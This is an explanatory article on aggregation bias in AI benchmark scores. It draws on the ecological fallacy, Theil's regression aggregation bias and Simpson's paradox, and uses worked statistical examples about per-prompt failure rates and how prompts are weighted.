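# Aggregation bias in AI evaluation scores: what an average over prompts can hide

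## What an average score measures

Aggregation bias is the error of assuming that what holds for an average also holds for the individual units being averaged. In AI evaluation, the average is usually a benchmark score. A benchmark is a set of test inputs, called prompts or items, with a rule for grading the answers. An evaluator gives a language model every prompt, grades each response as a pass or a failure, and reports the overall percentage. A failure is a wrong answer on a capability benchmark and a harmful answer, such as usable instructions for a crime, on a safety benchmark.

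Two models with the same average score can fail in different ways. One may fail occasionally on any prompt, while the other fails every time on a few prompts. Statisticians have studied for more than a century how averages over unlike units mislead about the individual units. Whether their warnings apply to AI evaluation depends on what a score averages, which depends on how a language model produces its answers.

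### The failure probability of a single prompt

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. When tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, even though the model hasn't changed.

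A model often fails in some responses to a prompt but not in others. The per-prompt failure probability, p, is the chance that one new response to the prompt is a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, defines such a probability for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and treats each response as an independent trial with that probability of failure. The obvious way to measure p, which also appears in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), is to sample many responses to one prompt and calculate the fraction that fail.

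In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models and collected 20 responses to each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) makes responses more consistent, but 5% to 12% of requests still received more than one label, which Larsen attributes to small irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics chips and to inconsistency in the judge.

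*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) drew 50 responses per prompt from four open models on four capability benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a model's chance of answering a given problem correctly was usually close to 0 or 1. On benchmarks that require longer reasoning, the chances were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1.

A benchmark score is a weighted mean of these probabilities. If there are n prompts with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, the mean is

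m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Most benchmarks give every prompt the weight 1/n. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) question this assumption, since some prompts separate strong models from weak ones much better than others.

Suppose two imaginary models both have an average failure rate of m = 0.01. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, so p = 0.01 for all of them. Model B always fails on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest, so p is 1 for those few prompts and 0 for the others. A user of model A runs a small risk with every request, while a user of model B runs either no risk or is certain to get a failure, depending on the request.

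### The score and the quantity it estimates

An evaluator can't observe m directly, so they estimate it by averaging a finite number of passes and failures. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand, and it depends on choices that evaluators often make without stating them. Two evaluators can measure the same model without error and still report different numbers because they chose different estimands.

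An average score depends partly on which prompts it includes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains two sets of safety figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the first, the company collected conversations on which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For the second, it sampled real conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded those replies. From this it forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. The two sets of figures aren't interchangeable, because the first is useful for checking whether a new model improves on known weaknesses and the second for forecasting how often users will encounter a violation.

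An average also depends on how the same prompts are weighted. In a uniform sample of real conversations, common kinds of request count for more than rare ones, whereas a benchmark with ten prompts per topic gives every topic equal weight. Model A's score is 1% under any weighting, but model B's depends on how much weight goes to the prompts it fails. B's failure rate in use is 0.01% if those prompts make up one in ten thousand of the requests users send, and 50% if they make up half.

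Averaging over more responses per prompt makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't change m itself. The quantity being estimated does change if the evaluator counts a prompt as failed when any one of its responses fails. With two responses per prompt, model A's failure rate under that rule is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, while model B's stays at 1%.

An average score also depends on how the evaluator generates the responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results and gives a small example. Suppose that on a set of true-or-false questions a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, for an average of two thirds. At temperature zero, every question with a chance above one half becomes a certain success and every other question a certain failure. The average rises to three quarters,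 although the model has not improved, because the evaluator is now measuring something different. In practice, the score can rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% under greedy decoding (temperature zero) and 29.0% under sampling on the reasoning benchmark MuSR, but 74.5% and 71.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

Broadwater found that models with similar scores on a conventional safety test can have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. The conventional test used three responses per prompt at temperature zero, while the repeated sampling also covered temperatures of 0.5 and 0.8, so some of the difference may come from the change in temperature rather than the extra responses.

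Last, the score depends on what counts as a failure. By one judge's labels, the same Llama model in Larsen's experiment refused 83.1% of the time, answered partially 10.9% of the time and complied fully 5.9% of the time. Its failure rate is about 6% if partial answers are acceptable and about 17% if they are not. Broadwater counts any response that isn't both safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. OpenAI's main safety metric measures only whether the output breaks the relevant policy, so harmless gibberish would presumably pass.

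An average score can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, a distinction the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes in *New Report*, its announcement of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions from which those might have come. The uncertainty of the estimate depends on which is being measured. Model B gets the same score every time it takes the same test, so its benchmark accuracy is known exactly after one run. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a fresh set of prompts could contain more or fewer of the ones it fails.

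Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that evaluators should measure performance on a fixed set of prompts only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Otherwise, people care about the ability behind the answers. That seems right for most benchmarks, although a safety team checking that it has fixed a list of known failures also has good reason to care about those exact prompts.

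### Splitting the variance

We can quantify the difference between A and B. Suppose we choose a prompt at random, using the weights as probabilities, and collect one response. Let Y be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. The mean of Y is m. The variance of Y, the average squared distance from the mean, is the mean of Y² minus m². Since Y is always 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, so the variance is m − m², or m(1 − m).

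That total has two parts. For a prompt with failure probability p, responses vary among themselves with variance p(1 − p). The average of this over prompts is m minus the mean of p². The prompts also differ from each other, and the variance of p is the mean of p² minus m². Add the two parts together and the mean of p² cancels:

m(1 − m) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

| | Model A | Model B |
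|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability, m | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean of p(1 − p), within prompts | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Variance of p, between prompts | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Total variance, m(1 − m) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The total depends only on the average score m, so any two models with the same score have the same total. Only the split contains information about how failures are spread over prompts.

The split also determines how much an evaluator gains from extra responses. With n prompts drawn from a wider population and k responses to each, Zhang and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated score is the within-prompt part divided by nk plus the between-prompt part divided by n. With 1,000 prompts and one response to each, the standard error (the typical chance error in the score) is 0.31 percentage points for both models. With ten responses to each, it falls to 0.10 points for model A but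 stays at 0.31 for model B, because asking B the same question again adds no new information. In an intermediate case that Miller works out, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second response per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and further responses can never cut it by more than two thirds in total.

### Why one response per prompt is not enough

Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 prompts at random and collects one response to each. For both model A and model B, each result is a failure with probability 0.01, independently of the others. For B, this is because each draw has a 1% chance of landing on one of its bad prompts. The two models' lists of passes and failures therefore have the same statistical distribution, so no calculation on those lists can distinguish the models, however many prompts the evaluator draws.

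Knowing the prompts' topics helps a little. If all the failures concern medication doses, the evaluator learns that the probability of failure is higher for that topic. But a 20% failure rate on dosing questions could still mean either that the model fails every such question one time in five, or that it fails a fifth of them every time and never fails the rest.

A second response to each prompt reveals the difference between the two models. Under model B, the same hundred or so prompts fail again. Under model A, about a hundred prompts fail again in the second round, but almost all of them are different from the first set, and on average only one of the 10,000 prompts fails both times.

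The general rule follows in two lines. Call the two results for a prompt Y₁ and Y₂. If the responses are independent once the prompt is fixed, the chance that both fail is p², so across prompts the mean of Y₁Y₂ is the mean of p². Subtract m² and the result is the covariance of the two responses, a measure of how far they fail together:

covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ = mean of p² − m² = variance of p.

It is zero for model A and 0.0099 for model B. An evaluator can therefore estimate both parts of the split from two responses per prompt, even though two responses give very little information about the p of any single prompt.

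The more obvious method is to estimate each p by the fraction of failures and take the variance of those fractions. Unlike the covariance, this estimate is too large on average, because chance alone makes the fractions differ. It exceeds the true variance of p by an average of the within-prompt part of the variance divided by k. With one response per prompt, this method would attribute all of model A's variance to differences between prompts, although its prompts don't differ. Even with 50 responses per prompt, model A's prompts would appear to differ by a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

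It assumes that repeated responses are independent. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation, since responses from a deployed system may share the state of the model or the servers behind it. If a service stored its first reply and returned it again, model A would look like model B. A judge can also make a model look more consistent than it is by always misreading the same kind of answer, or less consistent by labeling the same kind of answer differently each time. Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 label changes at temperature zero to the judge alone.

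Real models fall between A and B. NIST gives two examples from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of language models averaged about 83% correct both on questions about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more from question to question and less within each question than results on the argument task, so the table results were closer to model B and the argument results closer to model A.

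Wang, using data from many benchmarks, reports that resampling answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Wang measures the difference between two models on the same questions, and much of the difficulty that the models share cancels out of that difference. Each model's failure probabilities can still vary a great deal from question to question, so the result does not show that most models resemble model A. The data also cover only tests of correctness, and the balance between the two sources of noise may be different for safety.

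### Variation in level, effect and course

Everything so far concerns variation in level, meaning that at a given moment some prompts have a higher p than others. People usually mean this when they say an average hides something, and it is easy to find. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a mean rate of high-risk errors of 12.0% per question when models answered medical questions from memory. A small set of questions on which many models chose the same dangerous answer had far higher rates, several of them over 60% even after averaging across six ways of supplying the models with information. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted text drew full compliance in 45.9% of responses, well above the overall rate, while requests about self-harm got nearly the same label every time.

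Variation in effect arises when a change to the model, its settings or its instructions lowers p for some prompts and raises it for others. If a new round of safety training lowered p from 1% to 0 for half of model A's prompts and raised it from 1% to 2% for the other half, the score would stay at 1%. The training would appear to have done nothing, even though it changed p for every prompt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. When they raised the temperature, the average success rate of harmful requests stayed mostly flat, while the rate fell for many prompts and rose from almost nothing for others.

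Prompts can vary in course, meaning that their scores change differently over a sequence such as repeated attempts, the turns of a conversation or the steps of training. Suppose the average failure rate falls in a straight line from 100% to zero over a hundred training steps. Every prompt may have improved gradually, but the same line could also result if each prompt went from certain failure to certain success in a single step, with a different step for each prompt. In that case, no individual prompt's failure rate followed the line.

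A model can have any of these kinds of variation without the others. Model A has no variation in level, but the imagined training affects its prompts in opposite ways. Model B varies in level as much as a model with its score can, but a fix that halved p on every bad prompt would have the same effect on all of them. The variance of p, and therefore the method of two responses, captures only variation in level at one moment. An evaluator needs responses from before and after the change to learn about effects, and responses to the same prompts at several points during the change to learn about course.

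## The ecological fallacy: reading individual behaviour from group averages

The ecological fallacy is the error of assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds between the individuals in those groups. The word "ecological" comes from studies of areas, such as states or counties. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the classic demonstration. Sociologists then often lacked data on individuals, so they studied voting, crime or illness by correlating percentages across areas. Robinson used the 1930 United States census, which had data on both individuals and areas, to check whether correlations across areas could substitute for correlations across individuals.

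A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if two traits tend to occur together, negative if one tends to occur where the other is absent. Robinson correlated illiteracy with race and with birthplace, separately across people aged ten and over, across the 48 states, and across the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau grouped the states.

| Correlation with illiteracy | People | States | Divisions |
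|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the correlation across states has the same sign as the one across people but is nearly four times as large. For birthplace, the two correlations have opposite signs. Immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born people, but they had mostly settled in states where the native-born population was more literate than average. States with many immigrants therefore had low illiteracy.

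Robinson printed the counts behind the person-level correlations, so we can check them. About 9.9% of foreign-born people and 3.1% of native-born people were illiterate, and the counts give a correlation of 0.118, as Robinson reported. For race, the rates were 16.3% and 2.7%, and the counts give 0.202 instead of the printed 0.203. In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found a larger error in the state-level correlation for birthplace. Robinson had used the wrong state data, and they corrected the correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still negative, while the person-level correlation is positive.

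Robinson wasn't the first to notice the problem. A passage by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), cites a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and credits Selvin with the name "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

### Why the two levels can disagree

Group percentages don't show how traits combine within each group. In 1930, New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten and over, and 244,000 illiterate residents of any race. Those totals could be the same whether all of those Black residents were illiterate or none were. About 4,000 were, but nobody could work that out from the totals, and a correlation across areas uses only such totals.

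The split of the variance into a part within prompts and a part between prompts has a counterpart for two traits. Their total covariance is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance of the group averages. Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into a formula for correlations, which is Robinson's equation rearranged:

total correlation = ab × (between-group correlation) + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) × (within-group correlation).

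Here a² is the share of the first trait's variance that lies between groups, and b² is the corresponding share for the second trait. The between-group correlation weights each group by its size, and the within-group correlation is pooled across all the groups.

Suppose 4% of the variance of each trait lies between groups, so that a and b are both 0.2. If the between-group correlation is −0.6 and the within-group correlation is 0.15, the total correlation is 0.04 × (−0.6) + 0.96 × 0.15, or 0.12. These invented figures are close to Robinson's for birthplace. The strong between-group correlation has little effect on the total because the groups differ from each other much less than the people within them do.

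When a and b are equal, the total correlation is a weighted average of the between-group and within-group correlations. The between-group correlation can then match the total only if the within-group correlation does too. Robinson thought this very unlikely in practice, because traits usually correlate less strongly within fairly uniform groups than in the whole population. The between-group correlation is then larger than the correlation between individuals, so people who use it to judge individuals will overestimate how strongly the traits are related. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives a toy example of sixteen individuals in four groups, where the group averages correlate at 0.998 and the individuals at −0.07.

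### Aggregation bias in regression

Economists encountered the same problem in regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes when another changes by one unit. In *Aggregation in Large Dynamic Panels*, Pesaran and Chudik (2011) credit the econometrician Henri Theil as the first to ask, in 1954, what can be learned from aggregate data about simple individual relationships without time lags.

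Suppose each firm in an industry spends a fixed part of every extra pound of sales on new equipment. Call that part the firm's slope, s. An economist who has only industry totals regresses total spending on total sales. The expected result is

total slope = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each weight w is the amount by which that firm's sales typically change when the industry's sales change by one pound. The weights add up to one but need not be equal. Theil's aggregation bias is the gap between the total slope and the plain average of the firms' slopes.

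If one firm spends 20p of each extra pound of sales and another spends 80p, the average slope is 0.5. But if only the second firm's sales change, the total slope is 0.8. If the first firm loses one pound of sales whenever the second gains two, the weights are −1 and 2 and the total slope is 1.4, larger than either firm's own slope.

The bias disappears if all the firms have the same slope. Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, extend this to slopes that vary at random with the same expected value. Lee, Pesaran and Pierse (1990), in *Testing for Aggregation Bias in Linear Models*, develop direct tests for the bias and apply them to employment in 40 British industries.

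Epidemiologists had sometimes blamed ecological bias on confounding, which here means that groups with more exposure to a hazard also have a different risk for other reasons. Greenland and Morgenstern (1989), in *Ecological Bias, Confounding, and Effect Modification*, showed that severe bias can arise without confounding if the exposure has a different effect in different groups, which is called effect modification. Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, gives an example with two groups of 200 people.

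| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people exposed | 50% | 40% |
| Risk without exposure | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with exposure | 20% | 60% |
| Average risk | 15% | 30% |

Exposure raises the risk in both groups, and unexposed people have the same risk in both. But the group with less exposure has the higher average risk. A line through the two averages has a slope of −1.5, so exposing everyone would seem to lower the risk by 150 percentage points, which is impossible.

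The estimate is so far off because the two groups have nearly the same share of exposed people. Webster shows that grouping multiplies the bias that comes from ignoring the groups in individual data. The multiplier is the total variance of exposure divided by its variance between groups, or 1/a² in the notation above. In this example it is 99, which turns a discrepancy of −0.018 into one of −1.8. The multiplier falls to 1 if everyone in a group has the same exposure, since each group then behaves like one individual. Webster also warns that textbook examples tend to exaggerate the problem because they usually treat exposure as yes or no, which makes the multiplier as large as possible.

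Greenland and Morgenstern found that standardizing for the variables responsible for the bias, or controlling for them at group level, generally isn't enough to remove it.

### When aggregation does no harm

The economists Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches replied to this pessimism in *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960). They argued that economists never know the correct equation for each individual, and that the resulting errors can partly cancel in a total. According to Zellner's *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (2009), they presented two cases in which the aggregate equation explained more than the individual equations, contrary to one of Theil's theorems.

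Part of the explanation is that influences shared by all individuals add up, while influences specific to each one tend to cancel out. Pesaran and Chudik describe a version of this result by the econometrician Clive Granger. Suppose a shared influence accounts for 10% of the variance of each individual's behaviour, and independent individual influences account for the rest. In the total for 1,000 individuals, the shared influence accounts for about 99% of the variance. An equation containing only that influence would predict the total almost perfectly but each individual very badly.

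The factors that explain differences between groups can therefore differ from those that explain differences within them, even if every group responds in much the same way. *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems* (Pakes, 1979) describes such a case in American manufacturing. The factors that explained differences in research spending between industries were markedly different from those that explained differences within industries, although the industries had similar response parameters.

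Whether totals or individual data predict the total better is an empirical question. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, compared the two for British employment. The aggregate equation predicted marginally better for the 23 manufacturing industries, but the separate industry equations predicted much better for all 40 industries. They firmly rejected the hypothesis of perfect aggregation in both cases, so the aggregate equation could predict better even where aggregation was not harmless in Theil's sense.

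Shumway and Davis (2001), in *Does consistent aggregation really matter?*, observe that the literature has often split between predicting totals and estimating parameters. In their own tests on American farm data, aggregation caused errors, but smaller ones than choosing the wrong form of equation or ignoring how the data behaved over time. Some epidemiologists also think the warnings have gone too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticizes the belief that individual-level associations are always closer to the true causal relationship than group-level ones.

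These findings are compatible with Robinson's argument, because Grunfeld and Griliches defended using totals to explain totals, while Robinson objected to using group figures to explain individuals. An evaluator who wants to forecast a model's average score next year can reasonably work with averages, but a good forecast would not show which prompts the model will fail.

### A different meaning in machine learning

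In epidemiology, "aggregation bias" is another name for the ecological fallacy, as *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* notes. The term has a second meaning in research on fairness in machine learning. Harini Suresh and John Guttag, in a framework first circulated in 2019, use it for the harm that comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. One of their early examples was HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model may suit some patients badly.

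That is a fault in a model, whereas the ecological fallacy is a mistake in reasoning about data. A hospital could publish its diagnostic model's accuracy for every patient group and still be using one model where it needs several. A reader could also draw a false conclusion about individual patients from the average accuracy of a model that suits every group. Better reporting prevents the mistake in reasoning, but repairing the fault requires changing the model.

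### Individuals and groups in AI evaluation

Robinson's individuals were people and the groups were areas. In AI evaluation, several things can take each role.

| Individual | Group | Group average | Mistaken inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | All responses to one prompt | Per-prompt failure probability | Two failures common on the same prompts occur in the same responses |
| Prompt | All prompts given to one model | Benchmark score | Two failures common in the same models occur on the same prompts |
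| User | All users of one app | The app's failure rate | Users of a kind common in reliable apps rarely meet failures |
| Model | All models from one developer | The developer's mean score | Behaviours that go together across developers go together across one developer's models |

For any of these to be an ecological fallacy in Robinson's sense, both traits must be defined for each individual. Every person in the census had a birthplace and either could or couldn't read. But two benchmarks often have no prompts in common. One might contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, and the other harmless requests that it should answer. It is then meaningless to ask whether the two failures occur on the same prompts, because no prompt can produce both, but an evaluator could still ask whether they occur on the same topics.

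The comparison works if the evaluator grades the same responses for two kinds of failure. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 prompts, half asking for a calculation and half asking for sources, with every response checked for both calculation errors and invented citations. Suppose three models make calculation errors only on the calculation prompts and invent citations only on the source prompts, and each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

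| Model | Prompts with calculation errors | Prompts with invented citations | Prompts with both | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 10% | 0% | −0.11 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 0% | −0.25 |
| E | 30% | 30% | 0% | −0.43 |

Across the three models, the rates of wrong sums and invented citations have a correlation of exactly 1. Yet the two failures never occur in the same answer, and their correlation across prompts is negative in every model. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the model averages that an answer with a wrong sum is also likely to contain an invented citation. Only about 4% of the variance of each failure lies between models, so when we pool all the results, Robinson's formula gives a correlation of 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × (−0.30), or about −0.25.

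If every prompt asked for both a calculation and a source, the same averages could come from models whose two failures always coincide. The correlation between the two failures across prompts would then be 1 in each model. Suppose a developer installs a filter that withholds any response with an invented citation. The filter would also stop every calculation error if the failures always coincide, but none if they never do.

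The correlation across models is still useful for predicting one average from another. If a fourth model of the same kind made calculation errors on 25% of prompts, we could expect it to invent citations on about 25%. Correlations between real safety benchmark scores support such inferences, but they can't show that a model's different kinds of failure occur on the same prompts.

Even failures on the same prompt can occur in different responses. If a model refuses a request half the time and gives a harmful answer the other half, both failures are common on that prompt, but no single response contains both. Reporting only how often each failure occurs averages over responses, just as a benchmark score averages over prompts.

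The closest parallel to Robinson's immigrants involves users. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of the requests in a general chat app and 60% in a health app, and that the health app has better safeguards. In the general app, the model fails on 8% of medical questions and 4% of other requests. In the health app, it fails on 2% and 1%. The overall failure rates are 4.4% and 1.6%, so the app with more medical questions has fewer failures, although medical questions are twice as risky in both apps. A company that published only each app's overall rate and its share of medical questions would invite the wrong conclusion. (Simpson's paradox is a related reversal, in which a comparison within every group changes direction once the groups are combined.)

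### Where the analogy weakens

The sociologists Robinson criticized had to use group data because the individual data they needed didn't exist or weren't available to them. An AI evaluator has usually graded every response before calculating the average, so they can check whether two failures coincide by counting the responses that contain both. Welsch and Kuh make a similar point about economics, where aggregation has little appeal to someone who has nearly all the individual data. The fallacy is therefore a greater danger for people who read published scores than for the evaluators who calculate them, unless the evaluators discard or cannot share the individual results.

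An evaluator can also give every model the same prompts, whereas each person in the census lived in only one state. Robinson's change of sign came from immigrants' choices about where to live, and a fixed benchmark involves no such choices. If 20% of its prompts are in Spanish, that share is the same for every model tested, so the mix of prompts cannot explain differences between the models' scores. The mix can explain such differences in data from real use, where different people choose different models and ask them different things.

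Controlling the test also removes Theil's bias from many experiments. When an evaluator raises the temperature by the same amount for all prompts, every prompt has the same weight in Theil's formula, and the change in the average score equals the average of the changes on individual prompts. Pesaran and colleagues' test of perfect aggregation covers this case, because aggregation can be perfect either when individuals respond alike or when the make-up of the explanatory variable stays constant.

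The bias can return if the explanatory variable, such as answer length, changes by different amounts on different prompts. After an update, a model might write much longer answers to some questions and slightly shorter answers to others. Regressing average accuracy on average length over several such updates would give the most weight to the questions whose answers lengthened most.

Another advantage over the census is that an evaluator can sample the same prompt repeatedly, both before and after a change. Robinson had only one record of each person's literacy and could not rerun that person's schooling, so he could not tell how different schooling would have changed their chance of learning to read.

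Prompts don't form a natural population, and in this respect they are worse units of analysis than people. The census set out to count everyone aged ten and over, so Robinson's 0.203 applies to a definite set of people. But someone has to write or select the prompts in a benchmark, and an evaluator can turn one request into twenty by rewording it. If the benchmark above gained 1,000 easy prompts on which model D never failed, D's correlation between calculation errors and invented citations would move from −0.25 to −0.11, even though the model hadn't changed.

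Item-level data therefore solve only part of the problem. They show how failures combine on the prompts in the benchmark, but a correlation across those prompts can be as misleading about real use as a correlation across states was about people. A random sample of real conversations, like the one OpenAI used to forecast violations by GPT-5.6 Sol, comes closer to a census because it represents a defined set of requests. Even then, the individuals are requests rather than people, so a user who sends a thousand messages counts a thousand times as much as a user who sends one.

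## Simpson's paradox and the weighting of prompts

In Simpson's paradox, a difference found within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. For example, one AI model could be safer than another on both easy and hard prompts, yet have a worse overall score. Karl Pearson described related effects in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903, but the paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who published a paper on it in 1951.

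The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's example of 52 patients. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients (62%) and 4 of 7 untreated patients (57%) recovered. Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients (44%) and 2 of 5 untreated patients (40%) recovered. Treated patients did better within each sex, but when the sexes are combined, half of each group recovered (20 of 40 treated and 6 of 12 untreated). The difference disappears because men, who recovered more often than women with or without treatment, made up most of the untreated group but only about a third of the treated group.

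The best-known real case of Simpson's paradox is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments.

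| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four departments and a slightly lower rate in the other two. The gap in the totals arose because about half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. This isn't a full Simpson's reversal, which would require women to be ahead in all six departments.

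We can remove the effect of these choices by weighting each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants, for both men and women. According to the University of Pennsylvania notes, this gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that difference comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without that department, both rates are about 33%, so the figures are weak evidence of a general bias against men.

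### Choosing between the pooled and the split figures

Split figures can also mislead, and Simpson's own paper contains an example with the same numbers as the patients'. A pack of 52 playing cards has 40 plain cards, 20 of them red, and 12 court cards, 6 of them red. Suppose a baby has made some of the cards dirty, more often red cards and court cards. Among the dirty cards, 8 of 13 plain cards and 4 of 7 court cards are red. Among the clean ones, the figures are 12 of 27 and 2 of 5. Plain cards are red more often than court cards in both groups, but this is misleading, because exactly half of the plain cards and half of the court cards in any pack are red.

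*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) cites Hernán and colleagues (2011) for the difference between the two examples. A patient's sex affected both the treatment and the recovery, whereas the dirt on a card was an effect of its colour and type. No calculation on the 52 cases can distinguish these situations, so an analyst has to know how the data came about. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) makes the same point about medical studies, where the paradox becomes a problem of deciding which variables to adjust for.

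Pearl's rule for that decision is the back-door criterion. To measure a treatment's effect, an analyst should split the data by a third variable if the treatment doesn't affect that variable and the split blocks every non-causal connection between treatment and outcome. Sex meets both conditions in Simpson's medical example. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, then blood pressure measured after treatment fails the first condition, and comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure would hide part of the drug's benefit.

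In the Berkeley case, which figures to use depends on the question. The split figures are relevant to whether departments treated male and female applicants alike. The pooled figures are relevant to how much harder it was for women to get a place at all, including through any earlier pressures on their choice of subject. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, make only the more cautious point that aggregation can influence the conclusion. Pearl's rule is more useful here because it gives a reason to prefer one set of figures once the question is clear.

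For AI evaluation, the rule separates features of the prompt from features of the response. A prompt's topic is fixed before the model answers, so splitting scores by topic is safe in this respect. The length of the answer, however, depends on the model. Suppose a developer retrains a model to write shorter answers and gives the old and new versions the same 1,000 harmful requests.

| | Old version | New version |
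|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 500, of which 20% harmful | 100, of which 30% harmful |
| Short answers | 500, of which 2% harmful | 900, of which 3% harmful |
| All answers | 11% harmful | 5.7% harmful |

The retraining cut the number of harmful answers by almost half, although it seems to have made both long and short answers more dangerous. The pooled figure is correct here because the change in answer length was one of the retraining's effects.

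### Equal weights rule out a reversal

Discussions of Simpson's paradox often leave the impression that any average over unlike groups could hide a reversal. That is false for the most common kind of AI comparison, in which two models answer the same prompts and each prompt counts equally for both. Divide the prompts into subgroups with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Let model G's rates of safe responses in those subgroups be g₁, g₂ and so on, and model H's be h₁, h₂ and so on. Then

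G's score − H's score = w₁(g₁ − h₁) + w₂(g₂ − h₂) + …

If G is better in every subgroup, every bracket is positive. The weights are positive too, so the sum is positive and G has the higher overall score. This holds for subgroups of any number and size, as long as each has the same weight for both models. G's overall lead is a weighted average of its subgroup leads, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them.

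Pearl proves a causal version, the "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The retraining described above didn't meet that condition because it moved answers from the long group to the short one.

The result applies to differences between rates but not to every comparison of them, and odds ratios are an exception. Suppose G fails on 10% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, H fails on 50% and 90%, and the benchmark is half easy and half hard. The odds of failure (failures divided by successes) are nine times as high for H in both subgroups. Overall, G fails on 30% of prompts and H on 70%, so the odds are only 5.4 times as high for H. The overall odds ratio still correctly shows that H fails more often, but it lies outside the range of the subgroup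 ratios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equal weights keep the overall value within the subgroup range for most common measures of association, but not for the odds ratio.

With unequal weights, a reversal is possible. Suppose G and H now answer different sets of 1,000 prompts.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 95% of 200 safe | 90% of 800 safe |
| Hard prompts | 60% of 800 safe | 50% of 200 safe |
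| Overall | 67% safe | 82% safe |
| Overall, if half the prompts were easy | 77.5% safe | 70% safe |

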